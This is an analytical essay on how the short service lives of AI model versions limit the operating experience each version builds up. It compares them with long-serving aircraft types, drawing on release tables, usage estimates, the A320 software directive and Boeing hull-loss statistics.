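# AI release cadence and operating experience per model version: what short-lived models can teach compared with long-serving aircraft types

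## Why compare AI model versions with aircraft types?

Engineers judge whether a complex machine is safe partly by analysis and testing, and partly by what has happened in real use. Commercial aviation has a great deal of experience from real use. A manufacturer wins approval for one design, an *aircraft type*, which may cover several variants, and airlines may then fly it for decades. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, replace their leading models every few months. A *version* here means one fixed set of model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) as served to users. Each version is used heavily but for a short time, and it is an open question whether engineers can learn from billions of uses spread over many versions what they have learned from long service with one aircraft type.

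Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 998 million departures by large commercial jets since 1959, excluding Chinese, Soviet and post-Soviet designs. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, they send as many messages as that total in under ten hours. The daily figure has probably grown since, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) put it on the verge of a billion by mid-2026.

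But a message is much shorter than a flight and usually has less at stake. An airliner puts everyone on board at risk at once, whereas most messages ask for practical guidance, information or help with writing. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the United Nations University figures, these three uses make up nearly 80% of conversations. Flights average about two hours by Boeing's totals, and each includes a takeoff, a landing and any weather in between. A chat reply takes seconds or minutes, and several messages often belong to one conversation.

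People are more likely to notice a failure in an aircraft than in an AI model, and this difference matters most for learning. Boeing's list of 2025 accidents has 36 entries, including tail strikes in which nobody was hurt. (It omits Air India Flight 171, the deadliest crash of the year, because an international validation group still classed the cause as unknown when Boeing published.) Aviation also has flight data recorders and voluntary reports from crews, controllers and mechanics. One US reporting system received more than 106,000 of these reports in 2023, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). A chatbot's wrong answer leaves no physical damage for anyone to find. United Nations University reports that good exchanges outnumber bad ones by more than four to one, but this figure measures user satisfaction. It comes from automated classifiers,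 with no human reading the raw messages, so a user who believed a false answer would presumably count as satisfied.

The 998 million departures also span dozens of aircraft types, and the messages span a succession of model versions, so neither total is the operating record of any single design that might fail.

### Two arguments about short-lived versions

The argument for replacing AI models quickly begins with how much they are used. An *exposure* is any occasion on which a system could fail, such as a flight, a conversation or a task carried out by an AI agent. The world's jet fleet made 33.1 million departures in 2025, so a fault that occurs once in a million exposures would appear about 33 times a year. Among 2.5 billion daily AI messages, it would appear 2,500 times a day. If the developer notices those failures and corrects them in the next version, a few months of use might be as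 useful as decades of aircraft service.

OpenAI has defended this approach most explicitly, under the name "iterative deployment". Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) describes the policy as releasing a system, learning from how people use it and refining its safety measures accordingly. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI justifies the policy by saying that it no longer expects artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden break. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that in such a world the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, praised most of the statement but disputed its account of the past.

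OpenAI could also point to what it had learned from giving people access to its models. It opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside developers in 2020. After two years of such access, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". This is an argument for learning from operation over forecasting, and the history of aircraft software gives it some support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write as engineers of critical systems and are sceptical of current AI safety practice, but they say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its specification. They trace the failures to requirements that misjudged the hazards or the world the aircraft would fly in. Real-world use may reveal a mistake in the requirements that checking the product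 against them would miss.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has compared AI with aviation. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as expecting AI to become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement". His comparison only partly supports the argument that this process can be compressed, though. He told an interviewer in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", which doesn't imply that months could be enough. The magazine's editors added that thousands of passengers had died in the process. Boeing counts 30,434 people killed on board since 1959. The case for refinement by trial and error therefore also assumes that the errors will be small enough to survive and learn from. LeCun accepts that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, but denies that it could wipe out humanity.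 The aviation record offers little reassurance to those who doubt him on this, since no single crash could have ended aviation, let alone humanity.

The opposing argument is that operating experience is evidence only about the design that produced it. If a maker replaces a machine after ten thousand hours of use, those hours describe something no longer in service. On a mailing list for safety specialists, the systems engineer Les Chambers argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that claims based on safe operating hours are "invalidated every time you change a line ...", and equally when a parameter in a neural network changes. His example was the global outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 2 July 2019, when a tiny change, one bad firewall rule, took down a large part of the web despite the system's long prior record.

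Phil Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argues that each software update, equipment change or new operating area *can* make past driving data less able to predict future safety. The old data may still be informative, but someone has to show that they are. The National Academies note that some hazards become apparent only in real operation, that subtle ones need more data before anyone can characterise them, and that others emerge over years or decades as conditions change around a technology that had been safe. A model version that leaves service after some months may never encounter the hazards that take years to emerge.

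The two positions overlap. OpenAI itself acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which is close to what Koopman says about cars. The Cloudflare case shows that a small change can be disastrous, but not that small changes usually are. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicles, describes an "all-or-nothing" habit in which assessors often carry over the whole of an old record or discard it all. Neither extreme looks right for AI models. The dispute is over how much of the record still applies to a new version, which depends on what successive versions have in common and on how many failures anyone caught.

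### Counting failures in weights and in bolts

*Operating experience* is the record of exposures and observed failures in real use, together with what people learned from them. A billion conversations add a lot of exposure but little operating experience if nobody looked for failures in them.

The basic quantity is the *failure probability per exposure*, the chance that a randomly chosen exposure ends in a stated kind of failure. Reliability engineers call it the "probability of failure on demand". In 2025 the world's commercial jets had 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures, or about 1.1 per million. At the same rate, 2.5 billion messages a day would produce about 2,700 failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of failure, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even minor risks "may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale".

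"Randomly chosen" hides an important dependence. Exposures come in different kinds, and the *pattern of use* (the "operational profile", in reliability engineering) describes how often each kind occurs. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the shares of each kind, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the chances of failure within each, then the overall failure probability is

p = u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + …

Suppose a version gives dangerous answers to one in a thousand questions about drug doses and never fails otherwise. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns doses, the failure probability p is one in ten million. If a hospital chain adopts the product and the share rises to one in a hundred, p rises a hundredfold to one in 100,000, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

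Patterns of use change. In data that United Nations University describes, requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls such shifts a major challenge for every "proven in use" argument, which holds that a system is safe enough because of its record in earlier operation. Stability is not unique to aviation, but a fixed model version does not necessarily have a fixed failure probability. Developers can also alter the instructions, filters or routing around a model without changing its weights. This does not create a new version in the sense used here, but it may well change how often the whole product fails.

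A fault in a model's weights causes a *systematic failure*, one that is part of the design and recurs in every copy whenever the triggering conditions recur. Suppose a fault makes a model recommend a harmful mixture of cleaning products when a question takes a certain form. Every copy of that version has the same weights and so the same fault. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the harmful answer may not appear every time, but the chance of it is the same in every copy given the same input and settings. By contrast, if one bolt in one aircraft has a crack from the factory, its failure endangers that aircraft but not others of the same type with sound bolts.

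Aircraft have systematic failures, which come from the design, as well as failures of individual parts. The fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the cause as a failure to deal with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor. Every aircraft with the original design shared the weakness. Nearly all the interesting failures of a model version are systematic, because software does not wear out or break. As the National Academies explain, it keeps doing what it was programmed to do, and causes harm when people use it outside the intended context or when the specification was wrong.

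Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so a developer who finds a fault in them can remove it for every user by withdrawing or retraining the model once, without recalling a fleet for hangar work. Until someone finds the fault, however, every user is exposed to it. Running a million copies gives the fault more chances to appear, but still provides evidence about only one design.

### Three questions inside the word "experience"

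In April 2025 Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about departures from the company's safety team. The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI safety* (2025) records Altman's reply that roughly 10% of the world used the company's systems and that he was "very proud of the safety track record". Anderson answered that track record was not really the issue, because the power of the systems was growing so fast. Altman then said that the company learns to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. The exchange raised three questions about experience that need different evidence: how safe the existing versions were, how safe later ones would be, and how good the company was at building safe systems.

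Assessors can in principle estimate how safe a model version is from that version's own exposures. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Chambers was answering on the mailing list, notes that the standard calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A model version's weights are fixed by definition, which meets part of that assumption, but assessors still need to watch for changes in the pattern of use and the surrounding filters. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in the assessment. A version with a short, spotless record may be very safe, but its assessors may still be unsure that it is.

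Using the record of earlier versions to say how safe the next one will be requires a claim that it resembles them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which a new language model updates two earlier ones that both ran safely for over a year. The new model meets or exceeds their safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. The inference is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the benchmarks. The old record carries over if they measure whatever kept the earlier models safe, but if that was something nobody tested, the new model could match every score and still lack it. The paper warns that this kind of induction "cannot guarantee future behaviour", and the same is true of a new aircraft.

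A developer's process is good to the extent that its releases tend to turn out well. Strigini gives an example from aviation. Most large airliner types have had low accident rates, but when regulators certify a new type, they must decide whether it will be like most others or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. A good process makes the better outcome more likely, which gives regulators some confidence before the type carries passengers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore treats evidence about development and verification as a starting point, which operating data then strengthen or weaken.

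Each release counts as one piece of evidence about a developer's process for producing models. A developer that has released twelve versions has twelve outcomes, whether each version was used in a thousand conversations or a hundred billion. Heavy use makes each outcome easier to judge, as long as someone is looking for failures. Frequent releases add outcomes faster than aviation can, but they leave less time to assess each one.

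## How long does a model version stay in service, and how much use does it get?

A model version has two lifespans. Its *time as flagship* runs from its release until the developer releases a successor in the same product tier. Its *service life* runs from its release until the developer withdraws it from its own platform. For leading models of 2025 and 2026, time as flagship was mostly between three weeks and five months. Service life was usually a year or more at Anthropic and OpenAI, but at Google it was sometimes only two months.

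Most of these dates come from the developers' own pages. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* omits release dates, but it lists the earliest date each active Claude model could be retired, which is one year after its release. The earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 February 2027, so it was released on 5 February 2026. For older Claude models and for OpenAI's, the best guide to the release date is the date in the model's full technical name, which can be a week or two earlier. OpenAI's deprecation page gives the shutdown dates for its models. The Gemini dates come from Google's release log and, for November and December 2026, from the copy of it in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

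| Version | Released | Successor released | Withdrawn | Time as flagship | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 20 Nov 2024 | due 14 Jan 2027 | 106 days | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | about 80 days | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 3–4 months | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 13 Nov 2025 | due 11 Dec 2026 | 98 days | 16 months |
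| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 17 Feb 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 141 days | 14 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 | 93 days | 111 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 16 Apr 2026 | not before 5 Feb 2027 | 70 days | at least 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 28 May 2026 | not before 16 Apr 2027 | 42 days | at least 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 24 Jul 2026 | not before 28 May 2027 | 57 days | at least 12 months |
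| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 22 Sep 2026 | not before 24 Jul 2027 | 60 days | at least 12 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 2 Sep 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 20 days | 56 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | due 15 Dec 2026 | 28 days | 63 days |

The four Opus versions from 4.6 to 5 were each the flagship for an average of 57 days. At that pace, six or seven newer versions arrive during the service life of one, and on 5 December 2026 developers could still choose among six versions of Opus. Anthropic retires older versions because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with the number it serves, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It made an exception for Opus 3, which paying users can still use after its formal retirement in January 2026. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models,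 but a stored model gains no further operating experience.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites industry trackers that report model lifecycles shrinking from 18–24 months to 6–12. Developers' own dates only partly support this. Claude 3 Haiku lasted 25 months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16, but Anthropic's service lives have since levelled off at 12 to 14 months. Google's are less predictable. It released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025 with a retirement date one year later, according to its *Model versions and lifecycle*, but kept it running until June 2026. On 18 September 2026, Google announced that it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice", but on 2 November it gave notice that it would retire two of them.

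A count of releases can exaggerate how quickly versions replace one another. Google opened four Gemini 4 models to developers in the 36 days to 18 November 2026, but only Carbon replaced another of the four, Argon. Hydrogen replaced an older Flash model, and Neon was a faster, cheaper alternative to Carbon.

Even within one line, when a new version replaces an old one can depend on the product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol reached the company's work and coding products on 22 September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. But on 7 October OpenAI chose the older GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat with paying users. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Sol arrived in the work and coding products on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Sol had therefore been the newest of its line for seven weeks.

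### Users move to the newest version

A model version can stay in service while getting little use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it after some paying users objected, and withdrew it again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2. The share was low partly because people got the newer model unless they picked the old one. If these remaining users sent an average number of messages, GPT-4o was handling about 2.5 million a day. At that rate, it would handle fewer messages in a year than the rest of ChatGPT handles in nine hours.

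GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. The August 2024 snapshot therefore had no ordinary use in ChatGPT during the last 11 of its 29 months in service. Similarly, GPT-5 left ChatGPT after six of its 16 months in service.

Data on use by version are scarce outside the developers' own records. One source is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *Early adoption is the key to AI coding success*, a blog post by the software company Kilo, reports from the study that typically only 10–20% of a model's users were still using it after four months. Among those who adopted Claude Sonnet 4 at its launch, the figure was about 40%. OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily,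 so other users probably leave more slowly than these figures suggest.

Scientists take up and drop models more slowly, but they are also speeding up. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, counting a model as adopted only where it was part of the research method. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and fell. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays above half its peak, and found that it shortened by 23% with each successive release year. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2023 peaked after 18 months. The lifespan estimate included only models that had already peaked, which biases it towards short lifespans for recent models, though the result held when Trišović required a minimum age. Papers also appear months after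 the work they describe. Even so, 18 months is longer than the service life of Opus 4.1, so a developer may withdraw a version before researchers have published much about it.

Some commercial software stays on an old model version until it is shut down. Kim searched public code for changes that moved an application off a retired model, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after it. But Kim left out changes made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so developers who upgraded early don't appear in the data. Kim's two coders classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to software in production, and the study doesn't measure how much traffic the applications send.

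In Kim's results, only 8% of the applications moved to another provider, so most of them presumably sent the new version much the same kinds of request as before. Developers therefore had a good opportunity to run both versions on the same inputs and see where the new one did worse. Few seem to have done so, since only 4.5% of the descriptions attached to the changes mention an evaluation or a regression test (a check that what used to work still does).

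Users also learn how a particular version behaves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, argues that people develop habits and expectations around a model that may not carry over to a replacement, even one that can do the same jobs. Someone who has learned which of a model's answers to double-check may have to learn this again for its replacement a few months later.

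### How many exposures does one version get?

The number of exposures a version receives as the default model is roughly

N = m × d × s ÷ k

where m is the number of messages a day, d the number of days, s the version's share of the traffic, and k the number of messages that make up one exposure.

For ChatGPT, m was about 2.5 billion in mid-2025, and 60 days is a reasonable value for d. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*), and GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it as the default on 5 May (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade*, 2026). Free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026) and to GPT-6 Luna from 8 October. These changes came 63, 93 and 63 days apart.

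If one version handled every message and each message were an exposure, N would be 2.5 billion × 60, or 1.5 × 10¹¹, about 150 times the departures in Boeing's count since 1959. This is an upper limit for that volume of traffic, because several versions share it. Since August 2026, OpenAI has given free and paying users different default models, and paying users can choose others. It has not published how the traffic divides. A version with half of it would receive 7.5 × 10¹⁰ messages in 60 days, and one with a tenth would receive 1.5 × 10¹⁰. If a conversation is the exposure and averages five messages (an assumption for illustration), the version with a tenth of the traffic would still have three billion conversations, three times Boeing's total. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned drug doses, as in the earlier example, 300,000 of them would be relevant to that risk.

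OpenAI has not published a newer daily message total, and Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a continuously updated compilation, still gives 2.5 billion as the latest official figure. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and breaks messages down by purpose and country, but it does not give the total number of messages. At the mid-2025 rate of about 3.6 messages a day per weekly user, a billion users would send 3.6 billion a day, and the 60-day upper limit would rise to 2.1 × 10¹¹.

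That rate may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. That would raise the average as accounts age, but an influx of new users would lower it. According to CTV News, the billion also includes users of OpenAI's coding and work products, not only people who chat.

The message count omits API traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported six billion tokens a minute on its API, or about 8.6 trillion a day. If a typical request used 2,000 tokens, the API would handle over four billion requests a day, more than the number of ChatGPT messages. But the requests were spread over every model OpenAI offered, and one agent task may involve hundreds of requests. The estimate for a default version is therefore accurate to within about a factor of ten. It could be far too high for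 a version that is no longer the default. At GPT-4o's 0.1% share, a version would receive about 150 million messages in 60 days.

### What counts as the same version?

The estimate also assumes that the weights stayed the same for 60 days, but a product can keep its name when its weights change. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant 13 days after introducing it, and GPT-5.5 Instant 23 days after it became the default, without renaming either. OpenAI described the effects, such as fewer "teaser-style" endings and more natural prose, but did not say whether it had changed the weights. If it had, the first version under each name was used for only two or three weeks. An update to GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 was more clearly a new version, since OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to recognise signs of distress more accurately. The shortest service life in OpenAI's notes is that of a June 2025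 snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

Developers can usually avoid unannounced changes by requesting a model snapshot by its dated name. Providers can redirect other names to different models. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May. Google also redirects the names of models it has withdrawn. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a different tier. A company that sorts its incident reports by the model name in its own code would now attribute the newer model's failures to the older one. Anthropic and OpenAI reject requests for retired models, which causes more disruption but keeps such records more accurate.

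A product can also change while the weights stay the same. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions that set GPT-5.2 Instant's personality. That month it also reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings. It reduced the time at a third setting by mistake and corrected this 25 days later. The tools around a model can change too. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI let the browser in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, complete jobs on some websites that require the user to sign in. An error on those sites can lead to a mistaken booking or payment, where before it might only have produced a bad answer.

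Routers, the software that decides which model answers a given message, also complicate the record. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was using one to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to particular models. When it ended most automatic switching for paying users in September 2026, it kept the switching done for safety. This is a sensible precaution, but it changes how each version is used. A default model may have a good record partly because the router sent the most dangerous conversations elsewhere, so its record would be a poor guide to how it would perform without the router. To compare two versions fairly, an assessor would need to know which weights, instructions, filters, tools and routing rules were in force for each exposure.

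Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are an exception to these short service lives. OpenAI can withdraw GPT-5 but not gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025, because other people hold copies. Old software also persists on the machines that run such models. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured internet-accessible servers running Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines, over a year from February 2025. From October 2025 on, a 2024 release of the program was the second or third most common version, despite many newer ones. That finding concerns the program rather than model weights, but the study also found that one small model, SmolLM2, was the most common model from July 2025 on. The servers' listings show which models are installed but not whether anyone uses them.

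An open-weight version could in principle build up a record as long as an aircraft type's, but its developer does not see the conversations on other people's machines and cannot recall the copies if someone finds a fault. Many users also retrain the weights, and each retrained copy is a new version with its own record.

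## What does long service with one aircraft type provide?

While an aircraft type stays in service, its maker, the airlines and the regulators can find faults in the design, correct them on every aircraft and see whether the corrections work. Aviation law makes this routine. A regulator approves a design by issuing a *type certificate*, and the manufacturer builds aircraft to that design. Airlines report defects, and investigators look for the causes. If they find a danger that other aircraft of the same design probably share, the regulator issues an *airworthiness directive*, an order to inspect or modify them. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows.

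Few of the reports concern crashes. According to the National Academies, US rules require airlines to run a confidential reporting system that does not punish the people who use it, and to correct the shortcomings they find. Analysts also search flight recordings for "exceedances", moments when a value such as approach speed went outside set limits. On some ordinary flights, an observer in the cockpit notes what goes right and what goes wrong. When a major component fails in flight, engineers review its design, manufacture, maintenance and inspection schedule.

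Airlines, manufacturers and the regulator also pool their records, which helps them recognise problems that affect many operators. The main US data-sharing programme has taken more than 15 years to build, because airlines and unions needed to trust the protections before they would contribute sensitive data.

### From one flight to 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* and *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describe the event. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little altitude, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

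Airbus suspected an elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, and found that it was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* explains that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. In the worst case, the elevator might move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. According to EASA, a software update had introduced the weakness.

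Airbus alerted operators on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency directives the same day, without waiting for proof that the computer's malfunction was the cause. EASA called it only a "possible contributing factor". Before an aircraft's next flight, airlines had to install software version L103+, evidently the one that L104 had replaced, on each affected computer. They could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA also prohibited airlines from reinstalling L104.

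The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) gives the legal reason for acting, which was that the danger was likely to exist or develop on "other products of the same type design". One flight could therefore count as evidence about thousands of aircraft, but only because Airbus had found a probable cause and knew which aircraft had the same hardware and software. The order covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need the repair. The agency estimated three hours of labour for each, at a cost of $255. ch-aviation put the number of aircraft needing updates worldwide at around 6,000.

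After the emergency, Airbus published further repair instructions on 17 December. EASA put a revised directive out for comment in April 2026 and issued it on 8 July, 251 days after the JetBlue flight. The revision clarified which computers were unsafe, let airlines install newer ones and required changes to flight manuals. The emergency phase was about as long as Gemini 4 Argon's 28 days as flagship, and half the average for recent versions of Claude Opus. The whole process lasted much longer than a leading AI model usually remains a flagship, but less than the year or more that Anthropic and OpenAI usually keep a version in service.

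The JetBlue event was too minor to be among the 36 accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, but it led to changes on thousands of aircraft. Accident counts alone therefore understate what airlines and manufacturers learn from operation. EASA also invites reports of similar failures on products that its directive does not cover, including those with parts from other manufacturers. This way, a lesson from one aircraft type can reach another before the second has the same problem.

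The case also shows how much a single type can vary. EASA's directive names 41 models of the A319, A320 and A321, which share one type certificate but differ in engines and length. Only about a quarter of the US aircraft were in a configuration that might need the repair. Airlines and manufacturers can still learn from such a varied fleet because they keep detailed records of each aircraft. An AI developer has no fleet to modify, but to do what the FAA did, it would have to work out which other versions share a fault found in one.

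### Safety records by type

Boeing publishes the number of *hull losses* for each aircraft type. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it so badly that nobody repairs it. The table gives Boeing's totals and rates to the end of 2025. Dividing the losses by the rate gives the approximate number of departures.

| Aircraft | Hull losses | Hull losses with deaths | Hull losses per million departures | Departures (millions) |
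|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 103 | 51 | 1.76 | about 59 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 68 | 21 | 0.88 | about 77 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 23 | 11 | 0.16 | about 140 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 2 | 0.27 | about 7 |
| A320 family before the neo | 32 | 14 | 0.17 | about 190 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | about 25 |
| MD-11 | 11 | 6 | 3.41 | about 3 |
| 787 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not derivable |

Boeing's latest summary lists zero hull losses for the 787 only because it leaves out the Air India crash, whose cause was still undetermined. A similar rule seems to have lowered the 777's total, which fell from five hull losses in the summary for 2018 to four in the latest one. The earlier edition counted missing aircraft, but the new one leaves out accidents of unknown cause, so the difference is probably Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in 2014. When a type has so few accidents, a change in the counting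 rules can alter its record as much as a crash.

The 737-600 to -900 series and the older A320 family have the most solid records, with almost equal rates of 0.08 and 0.07 fatal hull losses per million departures. The newer families have had too few accidents for a firm ranking. Airlines have lost two 737 MAXs so far, compared with about one expected at the 737-600 to -900 rate, and one A320neo, compared with about four expected at the older A320 rate.

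The two established families also seem to have become safer with age. At the end of 2018, each had a lifetime rate of 0.19 hull losses per million departures. Since then, airlines have lost four more of the 737-600 to -900 series in about 44 million departures, or roughly 0.1 per million. They have lost seven more of the older A320s in about 57 million departures, or 0.12 per million. These are estimates from rounded rates, and Boeing sometimes revises its counts. Even so, the decline is consistent with airlines and manufacturers having learned from each type's problems.

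But Boeing reports that the hull-loss rate for the whole world fleet also fell, by 58% between the decade to 2015 and the decade to 2025. Better training, airports or air traffic control could have helped every type at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in these two families came from experience with their particular designs.

Long service also does not guarantee a good safety record. The MD-11 that crashed in Louisville in November 2025 was 34 years old, and the type's hull-loss rate is about twenty times that of the older A320s. But MD-11s have made only about three million departures, so by that measure the type has less operating experience than the 737 MAX.

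### How dangerous are a type's first years?

If experience with a single design matters a great deal, new types should have more accidents at first and fewer later. Engineers often draw reliability as a "bathtub" curve, in which failures are frequent at the start, become rare and then rise again as parts wear out. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* argues that computers have lengthened the difficult early period, turning the old "shakedown" into "test and debug", because it now takes longer to learn where design theory falls short of operational reality. However, this claim is about failures in general, most of which never lead to an accident.

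RAND's *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* gives some support to the idea of learning within a type. It found that safety-related parts became more reliable with years of service, provided that the operator kept up thorough maintenance and a programme of product improvement.

Accident data for airliners are too sparse to confirm the pattern. Boeing's summary for 2002 lists no hull losses for the 777, A330, A340 and 737-600 to -900, which had been in service for five to ten years. By the end of 2018 the four had a total of 30 hull losses. Because there were far more of these aircraft by then and they had made many more flights, the increase does not by itself show that they had become more dangerous.

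The 737 MAX had the opposite start. Boeing's summary for 2018 lists a rate of 4.90 hull losses per million departures, about 26 times that of the series it replaced. This rate came from one crash in roughly 204,000 departures. If that crash had happened in January 2019 instead of October 2018, the published rate would have been zero. By the end of 2025 the rate was 0.27, even though there had been a second crash.

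Airbus leaves the early years of each generation of jets out of its main comparisons. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* warns against relying on years with few flights and uses dotted lines for years with under a million. Airbus now starts its ten-year averages for each generation in that generation's tenth year of service. This makes the figures steadier but leaves out the period when a new design is most likely to surprise its operators. Few AI versions would stay in service long enough for Airbus to consider them suitable for comparison.

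### Lessons also pass between types

Airbus's data suggest that a new design can be safer than an old one that has made far more flights. The company divides jets into four generations by their technology. The third, from 1980, brought electronic cockpit displays and better navigation. The fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry out the pilots' commands and can block those that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. By the end of 2016, third-generation jets had made 361 million flights and fourth-generation jets 148 million. But over the previous ten years, the fourth generation had 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.19 for the third.

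Both generations have improved since. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* gives ten-year averages of 0.14 for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth. Over nine more years of service, the third generation's rate fell by about a quarter but remained above the fourth's 2016 rate. If airlines could learn only from the type they were flying, the generation with more flights should have had the lower rate.

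Engineers designed each new technology to prevent particular kinds of accident. Crews of earlier jets sometimes flew a sound aircraft into the ground because they had lost track of their position. Airbus found that fatal accidents of this kind were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second, and credits the new displays and ground-warning systems. Pilots of third-generation jets still sometimes lost control in flight, but such accidents were 91% rarer in the fourth generation. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* attributes this drop to the limits that fly-by-wire computers impose. Fourth-generation jets had made 257 million flights by the end of 2023, so this comparison is based on far more flights than any for a single new type.

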